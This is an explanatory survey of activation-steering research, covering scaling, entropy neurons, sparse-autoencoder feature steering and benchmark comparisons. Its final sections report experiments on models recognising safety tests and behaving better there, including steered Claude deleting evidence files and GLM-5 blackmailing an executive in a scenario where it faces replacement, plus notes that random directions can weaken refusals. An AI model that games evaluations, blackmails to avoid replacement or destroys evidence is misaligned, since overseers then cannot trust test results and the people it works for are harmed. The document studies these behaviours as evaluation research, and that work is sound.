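In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared scaling with rotation in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model. They moved the state of every token by a fixed distance at each of eight middle layers, either by changing its length or by rotating it towards a random perpendicular direction. The states were typically 15 to 25 units long.

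| | Rise in loss, distance 1 | Rise in loss, distance 5 | Verb agreement accuracy, distance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 0.009 | 0.70 | 69.1% |
| Rotation | 0.368 | 3.76 | 87.9% |

The agreement test checks whether the model prefers "the dogs run" to "the dogs runs", and the unedited model scored 89.5 per cent. The small rise in loss at distance 1 fits the derivation, since stretching a state by 5 per cent weakens later updates by only about 5 per cent. More surprisingly, the model still nearly always chose the right verb form at distance 5, where rotation almost doubled the loss from its baseline of 4.1.

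Vardhan and Teja suggest that a state's length encodes the token's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure, and that LayerNorm passes this on to the blocks. But the correlation between length and depth was only 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variance. They also gave the eight layers' blocks the normalised inputs from an undisturbed run, which undid 30 per cent of the increase in loss caused by scaling. This doesn't show that the blocks use length, because normalisation removes length from their inputs. Scaling at earlier layers could have changed those inputs by altering the balance of updates, and so the direction of the state.

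The pattern also depends on the model. At small distances in TinyLlama, scaling raised the loss about five times as much as rotation. Vardhan and Teja suspect the type of normalisation is responsible, because TinyLlama uses RMSNorm. But RMSNorm and LayerNorm both remove overall scale, so some other difference between the models may be the cause.

### Learned scaling factors

Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, trained many scaling factors at once instead of choosing one by hand. They multiplied vectors at selected layers and token positions by

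$$1 + \beta\alpha,$$

where each location has its own learned $\alpha$ and a shared $\beta$ sets the strength. One task used prompts such as "The capital of Germany is Paris. Q: What is the capital of Germany? A:". Training rewarded factors that made the model favour Berlin at $\beta = 1$ and Paris at $\beta = -1$. It penalised changes to the probabilities of other tokens, and it penalised large values of $\alpha$ so that most would stay near zero.

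This intervention is more flexible than multiplying one state by a positive number. A factor can be negative, which reverses the vector. In most of the quantitative comparisons, the team also scaled the outputs of attention and MLP blocks before adding them to the residual stream, which changes the weight of one block's update without affecting the weights of the others.

The method learns one number per layer and token, or 912 numbers for a 19-token prompt in GPT-2-XL. Learning a separate steering vector at each of these locations takes 1,459,200 numbers. Across many training settings on GPT-2-small, the two methods did about equally well at flipping the answer without disturbing other tokens. One set of results, for the capitals task, is less favourable to scaling. The scores below measure how far, in logits, the intervention fell short of flipping the answers, and zero is perfect.

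| Method | Training prompts | New prompts, same template | New template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned factors | −0.99 | −1.57 | −2.66 |
| Learned vectors | −0.06 | −0.12 | −2.16 |
| Factors computed from each state | −0.11 | −0.30 | −2.10 |

The fixed factors did worst on all three sets of prompts. The version in the last row computes each factor from the direction of the state it multiplies, so it can strengthen relevant tokens wherever they appear. Its results were much closer to those of the learned vectors, but no method transferred well to a new template.

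The scaling factors were easy to interpret because they tended to lengthen the activation vectors at the correct answer's token in the prompt and shorten those at the wrong answer's. When Stoehr and colleagues trained the steering vectors five times on one prompt, the vectors pointed in different directions each time, but the changes in their length were more consistent. A steering vector found by training is therefore not necessarily the only direction that works. The researchers suspect that much of the steering comes from the last token position, and factors trained only there identified many of the same attention heads as an earlier method.

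Scaling a single component can support a more specific conclusion than scaling a whole state. *Steering Prepositional Phrases in Language Models* (2025) multiplied the value vectors of one attention head in Gemma-2 by factors from −1 to −5. This made the model less likely to name an instrument after "with" and more likely to name an attribute. Scaling other heads had much weaker effects, which is evidence that this head in particular influences the choice. Strong scaling also produced more continuations that were neither.

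### Neurons that change confidence through normalisation

Scaling the whole state before the final normalisation has no effect, but lengthening it in only one direction can change the model's confidence. Let $n$ be a unit vector that is perpendicular to the final state $h$ and that the output matrix $W$ maps to almost zero. Leaving out the normalisation's constants, adding $b\,n$ gives the logits

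$$\frac{W(h + b\,n)}{\|h + b\,n\|} \approx \frac{Wh}{\|h\|}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + b^2/\|h\|^2}}.$$

If $b$ is three quarters of the state's length, all the logits shrink to 0.8 of their size, as they would at a temperature of 1.25.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that work this way in the last MLP block of GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and other models. These "entropy neurons" have large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. In GPT-2-small, they write almost entirely into about a dozen directions that the output matrix nearly cancels. To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation, once with the final normalisation responding as usual and once with its divisor held constant. Holding the divisor constant substantially changed the effect on the loss for the six entropy neurons,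 in some cases removing most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons.

Another experiment tested GPT-2-small on passages that repeated the same 100 tokens, which makes the second half easy to predict. Capping one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first half reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70 per cent. The neuron therefore normally makes the model less confident during repetition, which limits the penalty for confident predictions that are wrong.

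Fixing any of the three strongest confidence neurons at its average value changed the loss in ordinary GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing these neurons is only part of the reason. Entropy neurons also don't explain why post-training changes confidence, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same ones, with similar weights, in models before and after post-training.

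Entropy neurons may change a model's top answer, which adjusting the temperature alone can't do. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models false statements such as "Paris is the capital of Italy" and asked them to complete the same sentence again. In Phi-1.5, they fixed 12 entropy neurons at their average activations, then did the same to 100 random sets of 12 neurons for comparison. Among prompts where the model had given neither the true answer nor the one in the prompt, 2.5 per cent switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.3 per cent for the random sets. Where the model had given the true answer, 0.4 per cent switched, compared with 0.2 per cent. This small effect on the chosen answer is consistent with neurons that mainly change confidence but whose output the final matrix doesn't cancel completely.

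## Steering generated text with sparse autoencoder features

For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic hosted a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes answered as if it were the bridge, though the prompt didn't tell it to. Anthropic's researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the model's hidden states, found a feature that became active on mentions of the bridge, and held that feature at a high value while the model generated text.

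The demonstration suggested that a model can be made to write about a concept simply by finding the feature for that concept and increasing its activation. For this to work, the steered text must be on topic, be fluent and still answer the question, which requires more than the sensitivity to SAE directions that the plateau experiments measured.

### Adding, clamping and zeroing

Researchers use three edits to turn a feature up or down. In the formulas below, $z_f$ is the feature's activation at the current token and $d_f$ is its unit-length decoder direction.

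Adding $\alpha\, d_f$ to the state gives every token the same push, whatever the feature's activation.

Clamping replaces the activation with a chosen value $c$, so the size of the push depends on the token:

$$h' = h + (c - z_f)\, d_f.$$

Zeroing is clamping with $c = 0$, which gives $h' = h - z_f d_f$.

At a strength of 8, adding and clamping both move the state by 8 on a token where the feature is inactive. On a token where the feature already has an activation of 5, adding brings the total to 13, while clamping moves the state by only 3, for a total of 8. Most features are inactive on most text, so the two edits are nearly identical at first. They diverge once the steering works, because the model's input then includes its own sentences about the bridge, which activate the feature even without steering.

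Zeroing is easy to confuse with projecting out the feature's direction. They would be the same edit if decoder directions were perpendicular, but a dictionary with more features than dimensions can't have only perpendicular directions. Since $h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_g z_g d_g + \varepsilon$, the component that a projection removes is

$$d_f^\top h = z_f + \sum_{g \neq f} z_g\,(d_g^\top d_f) + d_f^\top(b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon).$$

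Zeroing a feature's activation removes only that feature's contribution to the state. Suppose feature 1 has the direction $(1, 0)$ and an activation of 2, and feature 2 has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and an activation of 5. Ignoring the autoencoder's bias and reconstruction error, the state is $(5, 4)$. Zeroing feature 1 leaves $(3, 4)$, which is exactly feature 2's contribution. Projecting out feature 1's direction leaves $(0, 4)$, so it also removes 36 per cent of the squared length of feature 2's contribution.

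The two edits can move the state in opposite directions. If feature 2 has the direction $(-0.6, 0.8)$, the state is $(-1, 4)$. Zeroing feature 1 moves it to $(-3, 4)$, while the projection moves it to $(0, 4)$. When feature 1 is inactive, zeroing it changes nothing, but the projection still removes part of feature 2's contribution.

Zeroing a feature may have no effect because later layers still read a large component along $d_f$ that comes from other features. Projecting out $d_f$ removes that component too, so any effect may come from damage to those other features. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) lists projection as a separate method that the team had not tried, and notes that it would affect several correlated features at once.

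### The error term and the unit of strength

All three edits leave the SAE's error term $\varepsilon$ in place. Another way to steer is to encode the state, change one activation, and pass the decoder's output on to the next layer. For an added strength $\alpha$, the result is

$$h' = \hat h + \alpha\, d_f = h - \varepsilon + \alpha\, d_f.$$

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives a steering formula that replaces the model's state with the SAE's reconstruction of it. This changes the model even when the steering coefficient $\alpha$ is zero, and the change may be large. If an SAE fails to capture 20 per cent of a state's squared length, the missing vector is about 0.45 times as long as the state, which is comparable to a strong steering vector. The right baseline is therefore the model running on unsteered reconstructions, not the unmodified model.

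The strength also needs a unit. One feature may never exceed an activation of 5 while another regularly reaches 50, so researchers often state the strength as a multiple $m$ of the feature's highest activation on a large sample of text:

$$\alpha = m \cdot z_f^{\max}.$$

Wu and colleagues, in *AXBENCH*, multiplied the steering factor by the feature's maximum activation as listed on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. Arad and colleagues instead multiplied it by the highest activation of any feature on the current prompt, so a factor of 2 means something different in their work.

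Neither convention fixes the angle by which the edit turns the state. If states in a layer have a norm of 100, a factor of 2 adds a vector of norm 10 for a feature whose maximum activation is 5, and a vector of norm 100 for a feature whose maximum activation is 50. If these vectors are perpendicular to the state, the first turns it by about 6 degrees and the second by 45.

### How much steering a model tolerates

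Anthropic tested how strongly Claude 3 Sonnet could be steered before it lost accuracy, using 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. The researchers added each feature's direction at nine steering factors between −20 and 20 and tested the model on the knowledge test MMLU. Accuracy was highest between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Results were similar on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. The researchers were surprised that the usable range was roughly the same for all 29 features.

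We would expect a shared range if the damage comes mainly from the size of the push rather than from what the feature represents. But the range of −5 to 5 is in the units of one experiment on one model. It also gives little indication of whether an edit inside the range does anything useful.

A later attempt to reproduce the Golden Gate demonstration with an open model found a much tighter limit on steering strength. It used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a feature for the Eiffel Tower at layer 15, about halfway through the network, whose highest recorded activation was 4.77. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure. At 11, it answered with repetitive gibberish. But when the model was asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect and it took 11 to get a clear mention of the tower, so no single strength suited both prompts.

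The best strength was about twice the feature's highest activation, or roughly half the typical norm of the hidden state, which turns the state by about 27 degrees. Anthropic's original work on Claude used 5 to 10 times the highest activation. On the Llama feature, that would be a strength of 24 to 48, or about 1.6 to 3.2 times the norm, and strengths above 20 almost always produced gibberish. The two findings may not conflict, because ten times the bridge feature's highest activation could still have been a moderate change if that activation was a small fraction of the norm of Claude's states.

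Even at its best setting, the steered Llama did much worse than the same model with a plain instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower in every reply. A language model graded 400 replies on *AXBENCH*'s three criteria, each from 0 to 2. The steered model averaged 1.03 for including the concept, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of each reply's three scores averaged only 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the prompted model. The steered model's 0.44 is well below the harmonic mean of its three averages, which is about 1, because the good scores were often on different replies. Some replies were fluent but didn't mention the tower, while others mentioned it but were incoherent.

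Clamping the feature instead of adding its direction made more replies mention the tower without reducing fluency. If both edits used the same value, clamping never pushed harder than adding, so a stronger push can't explain the gain. Clamping may have helped by not adding to the feature's activation when the model was already writing about the tower, since steering too strongly also reduced mentions of it. The finding may not generalise, because Wu and colleagues found clamping less effective than adding on Gemma models. Lowering the sampling temperature and penalising repeated words also made the Llama text more fluent, so part of the apparent limit on steering depends on the sampling settings.

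### *AXBENCH*: prompting and simple vectors do better

To measure how often SAE steering works beyond one famous landmark, Wu and colleagues tested it on 500 concepts at each of two layers in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They took the concepts from the labels of existing SAE features. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 replies that contained it, and the model under test supplied 72 ordinary replies. The supervised methods learned from these 144 examples. SAE steering needed no examples because it used the decoder direction of the feature labeled with the concept.

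For each concept, they then steered the models on ten everyday instructions at 14 strengths, with replies of up to 128 tokens. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to score it.

| Method | Average steering score (0–2) | Win rate against SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
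| Difference of means | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 43.0% |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 learns a single direction for both detection and steering. Difference of means computes a contrastive vector from replies with and without the concept.

SAE features scored only 0.165 on average. A reply with no zero on any of the three criteria scores at least 1, so at least five in six replies scored zero on at least one criterion. The difference of means did better, especially at earlier layers, but at least three quarters of its replies also scored zero on at least one criterion. Its lead over SAE features is small compared with the gap between either method and prompting. The win rate also counts a tie as half a win, even when both methods score zero.

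The linear probe also did not steer well, despite a detection score of 0.940, which was among the best in the benchmark. Its direction steered worse than the SAE features did.

The comparison favoured the SAE in one respect: every concept came from its dictionary, so it always had a feature with a matching label, which it wouldn't have with concepts chosen independently. But a language model wrote those labels from the passages that activate each feature. If a label is wrong, the SAE's feature does something other than what the label describes, while the supervised methods are unaffected because they learn from examples of whatever the label describes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE's poor result is at least partly due to the labelling.

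### Choosing features by their effect

Anthropic had already found that labels based on activating text can fail to predict the effects of steering. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent, but it also raised the age bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, compared with 3.9 for a feature about immigration. The model may have learned that these political views tend to occur together, which would explain the effect even though the label didn't predict it. Steering with random directions of equal length would help to distinguish this explanation from a general shift in how the model answers. In a limited comparison, prompting had side effects about as broad as those of steering with features.

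Arad and colleagues proposed a way to find the features that will steer well. For each feature, they first listed the 20 vocabulary tokens that its decoder direction would promote most if it went straight to the output layer. A feature has a high input score if those tokens are also the ones that activate it. To get the output score, they pushed the feature hard while the model read the neutral phrase "In my experience," and checked whether the listed tokens became likely:

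$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, $r$ is its rank, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Computing the score takes one run of the model per feature and requires no examples of the concept.

In a sample of 100 features from each layer of the two Gemma models, those in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between tended to score low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

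For example, a feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, a feature at layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. The tokens associated with it were forms of "hair", and at a suitable steering strength the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

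Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of listed tokens per steered text, from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Random subsets of the same size produced no significant gain. The result is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success both count the same tokens. The filter also helped when applied only to late-layer features, so its benefit doesn't come solely from selecting late layers.

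The rerun of *AXBENCH* is a better test because a language model judged how well the text matched the concept. The table shows the scores for the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
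| Difference of means, Wu and colleagues | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, Wu and colleagues | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But much of the improvement appeared when they reran the benchmark, before any filtering. At layer 31, the rerun multiplied the score by 2.8 and the filter by only another 1.2. At layer 20 the filter contributed more, multiplying the score by 1.9 after the rerun had multiplied it by 1.5. Arad and colleagues suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher scores before filtering. Either could also have raised the scores of the other methods, which come from the original benchmark.

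The filtered averages also cover only the features that passed. In the random sample, even a cut-off of 0.01 excluded about 60 per cent of features. Someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose feature falls below the cut-off still needs a vector, and the supervised methods had to supply one for every concept. The experiment is therefore good evidence that output scores predict which features will steer, but much weaker evidence that SAEs match supervised steering in general.

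The output score is also biased toward concepts that a single token can express, because it depends on one token becoming likely. It suits "hair" better than sarcasm or legal caution, which a model can express in many ways.

Steering can also use several features instead of one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour was suboptimal across several tasks and steering methods. Features whose directions were similar to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well. This may result from feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several narrower features, so that a ranking by correlation leaves out some useful ones. Combining features doesn't always help much; in the Eiffel Tower experiment, steering eight features across four layers was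 only marginally better than steering one.

### A month feature that writes years

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured what a steered model writes without relying on labels or a judge. They steered Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 with a feature's decoder direction and generated 896 short continuations. Then they fed the finished text back through the unsteered model and recorded which SAE features it activated. The effect of the steering is the vector of differences

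$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[z].$$

They set each vector's strength so that it raised the model's loss by 0.5. Unlike a fixed length, this compensates for the model being more sensitive to some directions than to others.

One feature was active on the names of months, but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. This happened because the feature was active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. Another feature was active on "say" and increased the activation of a feature for "hello". Chalnev and colleagues describe the month feature as a cherry-picked example, so it doesn't indicate how common such mismatches are.

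The month feature is a poor control for making a model write about months, but it may be a real part of the model's computation. A model that has just read "1st of January" should expect a year, and adding the direction produced that expectation where no date was present. A judge who scored the text for mentions of months would have recorded a failure. For the question of what a hidden state encodes, the mismatch is more informative than a success would have been, since it suggests what later layers do with the information. (It doesn't prove that they do the same at natural strengths.)

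Some of the measured effects had little to do with dates. The largest change for the month feature, more than three times the next largest, was in a feature that is active on 45 per cent of tokens and has no clear pattern. Such a change may be a general sign of disturbance.

Chalnev and colleagues then built a steering method that tries to cancel such general effects. They measured the effects of 50,000 decoder directions from a larger SAE and fitted a linear rule, $\hat y = xM + b$, that predicts the effect of any steering vector $x$. The constant $b$ is the part of the prediction that doesn't depend on the vector. To steer towards feature $j$, they used

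$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|},$$

where $M_j$ is the column of $M$ for that feature. The first term raises the target feature in the written text, and the second pushes against the features that steering tends to raise whatever the vector.

The new vectors averaged 0.36 at their best strengths across nine topics, on a score from 0 to 1 that multiplies relevance by coherence. Contrastive vectors averaged 0.22 and plain decoder directions 0.13. For London, the decoder direction scored 0.006 and the new vector 0.54, although both aimed at a London feature in the same SAE. The SAE could therefore recognise text about London, but the direction it uses to rebuild hidden states was almost useless for producing such text. However, decoder directions beat contrastive vectors for weddings and praise, so the ranking depends on the concept.

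### Difference of means and neurons in 2026

Later comparisons also favoured simple vectors. A 2026 survey lists language-steering scores of 84.5 for difference of means and 42.3 for its SAE version, but cautions against inferring a cause from the gap. One plausible cause is that a difference of means includes everything that separates two languages on average, while a vector built from SAE features leaves out whatever the dictionary misses or splits among features that nobody selected. The choice of layer or strength could also produce a gap this large.

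If an SAE's decoder directions have no special advantage, experimenters could instead steer with directions the model already contains. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried this in open-weight models, using the vectors that individual MLP neurons write to the residual stream. They selected neurons by the passages that activate them, by automated descriptions and by the Jacobian lens. The neuron vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

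The selection took account of a neuron's output as well as its input. An example from the companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), shows why that matters. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the Gospel of John. An automated summary of the text that activates the neuron leaves out the name, so a researcher looking only at the inputs would probably have concluded that the neuron responds to unrelated topics. The neuron also promotes the name only when its activation is negative, so adding its vector with a positive sign would steer the model away from the name.

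The result weakens the practical case for training an SAE for steering. Its implications for the model's units of computation are less clear. The model does write a neuron's vector, but adding that vector at every token, at a strength chosen to change the text, does not reproduce what the neuron does in an ordinary run.

### Random features as a control

None of these scores alone shows that an effect is specific to the chosen feature. A natural control is steering with another feature drawn at random from the same dictionary. Its decoder direction comes from the same training process, so it is likely to resemble the target direction more closely than an isotropic random vector would. The drawback is that the random feature also represents something. If it represents source code, for example, the control measures the effect of pushing the model towards source code.

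In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this control when they tried to make Qwen3 models refuse requests. They tested every feature that was active on at least five tokens of a sample refusal and kept the most effective one. They then added its decoder direction at every token except the first. The table gives refusal rates for the 4-billion-parameter model on XSTest, a set of prompts designed to expose excessive refusal, and on a mixture of other prompts.

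| Steering | XSTest, safe | XSTest, unsafe | Mixture, safe | Mixture, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 68.5% | 0.8% | 76.0% |
| Random feature | 3.1% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| Target feature | 51.6% | 95.0% | 28.5% | 93.0% |

He and colleagues write that the random feature made refusals collapse on both safe and unsafe prompts, but the model had refused almost no safe prompts to begin with. The target feature raised refusals on both kinds of prompt, and on XSTest the model refused half of the harmless requests. The feature therefore seems to make the model refuse more in general rather than recognise harm better.

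Refusals on unsafe prompts may have collapsed because the model started to comply with harmful requests or because it stopped writing sensible text. The scoring can't separate the two, because it counts a reply as a refusal only if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", which gibberish doesn't. The target feature produced a similar collapse when the researchers raised its strength too far. If the random feature became disruptive at a lower strength than the target did, the control compared a working edit with one that stopped the model from writing sensible text.

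The comparison still rules out the explanation that any push of this kind makes the model refuse more. But the target had an advantage because it was the best of several candidates, while the control was an arbitrary feature. A fairer test would search through just as many random features, use the best strength for each, and check that the replies still make sense.

Refusal is also much easier to suppress than to produce. Korznikov and colleagues found that random directions and ordinary SAE features were similarly able to weaken refusals. An SAE feature that makes a model comply with harmful requests therefore needs a stricter control than one that makes it refuse, because steering in a random direction may well make it comply too.

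## Steering away evaluation awareness, with unrelated vectors as controls

Before releasing a model, developers often place it in invented situations where it could do harm. A model that recognises such a situation as a test may behave better there than it would in real use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the term "evaluation awareness" for models recognising that they are being evaluated and changing their behaviour as a result. The term need not imply anything like human awareness, and *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) applies "aware" only to what a model's responses suggest. In an experiment by the lab Neo Research, covered in The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent on a measure of this behaviour and GLM 5.1 39 per cent.

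Evaluators can try to use steering to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. They find a direction that seems to represent being tested, subtract it while the model runs, and repeat the test. If the model now misbehaves more, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But steering with random features or random directions can also weaken a model's refusals, so evaluators need a control that disturbs the model just as much without touching its representation of tests.

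### Claude Sonnet 4.5: random features as the control

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers subtracted 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Ten were decoder directions of SAE features. Four of these features, including one labelled "Fake or suspicious content", had become more active on misalignment tests during training. The other four vectors were contrastive. "Testing vs. Conversation", for example, was the difference between the hidden states for a sentence describing the assistant as being tested in a simulated conversation and one describing it as simply having a conversation.

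The main test used 100 scenarios that tempted Claude to misbehave. Subtracting any of the 14 vectors made Claude less likely to mention that it was being tested, and subtracting some of them also led it to take misaligned actions. The effect was smaller on a research sabotage test and absent on a test about financial crimes.

| Test | Mentions of testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective vector |
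|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control in the tempting scenarios, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced talk of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that Claude doesn't misbehave whenever it is steered that strongly along an SAE direction. The control is less suited to the contrastive vectors, because the researchers multiplied those by a common coefficient without making their lengths equal. A contrastive vector longer than the random features could have had a larger effect just because of its length.

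In one scenario, Claude played an assistant at a company that had been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and could delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Without steering, Claude refused and did not mention a test. It deleted the files without discussing whether it should when the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector was subtracted. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that Claude had recognised the test without saying so, but notes that the steering may also have damaged its reasoning.

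Anthropic raises another possible explanation, that the vectors mix evaluation awareness with something about ethics. It considers this unlikely because the contrastive prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour, and the SAE features don't appear to represent such behaviour.

### Claude Opus 4.6: unrelated sentences as the control

The result was weaker for the next model, Claude Opus 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* notes that steering made it talk less about being tested but hardly changed how often it misbehaved. Hua suspects that a change in training made the model rely less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

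Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) introduced a different kind of control vector, made from pairs of sentences with similar structure but no bearing on alignment, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". The evaluation vectors included "Testing vs. Conversation" and one averaged over various prompts written by Hua and colleagues.

The researchers took each vector from every layer and steered at a strength of 0.1, where 1.0 is the average length of a hidden state in the middle layer. A single addition at this strength turns the state by only about 6 degrees. Steering at every layer is much less gentle, because the residual stream keeps what each layer adds. Ten additions in the same direction would together be as long as the state and could turn it by 45 degrees, if the blocks in between didn't respond to the change.

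In simulated conversations run by an auditing model, only steering with the "Testing vs. Conversation" vector clearly increased misaligned behaviour, mostly by making Claude more cooperative with misuse and harmful system prompts. The other evaluation vectors and the unrelated ones had much smaller effects. In the blackmail, research sabotage and crime-framing tests, misalignment stayed near zero with every vector. Anthropic suggests that Claude may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than in tests. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how Claude recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this in deployment.

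Anthropic also checked whether steering had stopped Claude from recognising tests or only from talking about them. It used an activation oracle, a model that describes hidden states in words, on 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript. A transcript counted as evaluation-aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned testing. By this measure, steering reduced awareness substantially but left it fairly common, although Claude had almost stopped talking about tests. The rule is very sensitive to errors by the oracle. If the oracle wrongly mentioned testing for 2 per cent of tokens, and these errors were independent, it would flag 64 per cent of transcripts even if Claude was unaware of being tested in all of them.

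Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found another gap between models' internal signals and what they say about being tested. They used 16 of Hua and colleagues' prompt pairs, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:", to compute an evaluation direction for each of six open models. At the best layer, the direction distinguished benchmark prompts from ordinary ones reasonably well. But a prompt's position along it barely predicted whether the model talked about being tested, with correlations below 0.19 at every layer. Adding the direction could still make models talk about tests more. Less talk of testing after steering is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer represents the situation as a test.

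### A book on a shelf changes the blackmail rate

UK AISI's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026. They used a blackmail scenario in which the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it is about to be replaced, and discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. The main source for the details is Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post.

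The team steered at all layers at once, as Anthropic had, and used mathematics and function-calling benchmarks to check that the model still worked. They tried many vectors built from unrelated sentences alongside the evaluation vectors. One was the difference between "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top" instead of "bottom".

The shelf vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector from Hua and colleagues' prompts did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. Steering towards the top shelf often made GLM-5 state that it was in a test, and it didn't blackmail anyone. If the vector had been labelled "evaluation awareness", these results would have looked like strong support for the label.

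This weakens Anthropic's argument that its vectors are unlikely to affect ethics directly because the prompts don't mention ethics. The shelf sentences mention neither ethics nor tests, yet steering with them changed how often GLM-5's outputs mentioned being tested.

The effects also didn't always grow with the steering strength. Some vectors reduced mentions of testing while also making blackmail less common among the replies that didn't mention a test. This seems to contradict the idea that the model holds back because it recognises a test, but it could result from how the replies are sorted. Suppose 60 of 100 replies mention a test and none of those contains blackmail, while 30 of the other 40 do. If steering only makes 40 of the 60 stop mentioning the test, the blackmail rate among replies that don't mention one falls from 75 to 37.5 per cent. The rate across all replies is a safer measure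 because it stays at 30 per cent.

The team also tried two vectors meant to change the purpose the model attributes to the test, such as measuring safety or capability. In preliminary results, these worked at least as well as trying to remove the idea of a test altogether. The purpose might matter because, in *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its abilities than when it treated the request as a test of its boundaries. A vector that suppresses both ideas could therefore raise or lower compliance.

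According to Smith, the UK AISI researchers still think Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real evaluation gaming, though they want more work before anyone relies on the results. That seems to me a reasonable description of the evidence on Claude, where the controls had small effects in Anthropic's own tests.

Given the GLM-5 result, researchers can't assume an unrelated vector is neutral and have to measure its effect in each model and scenario. The result doesn't show that those controls failed.

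### Why the shelf vector is a harder control than noise

Isotropic noise lies mostly in directions that later layers barely respond to. The shelf vector, like the keyboard-mashing vector that disrupted GPT-2-XL, is the difference between two hidden states the model produced, so more of its length probably lies in directions in which real hidden states vary.

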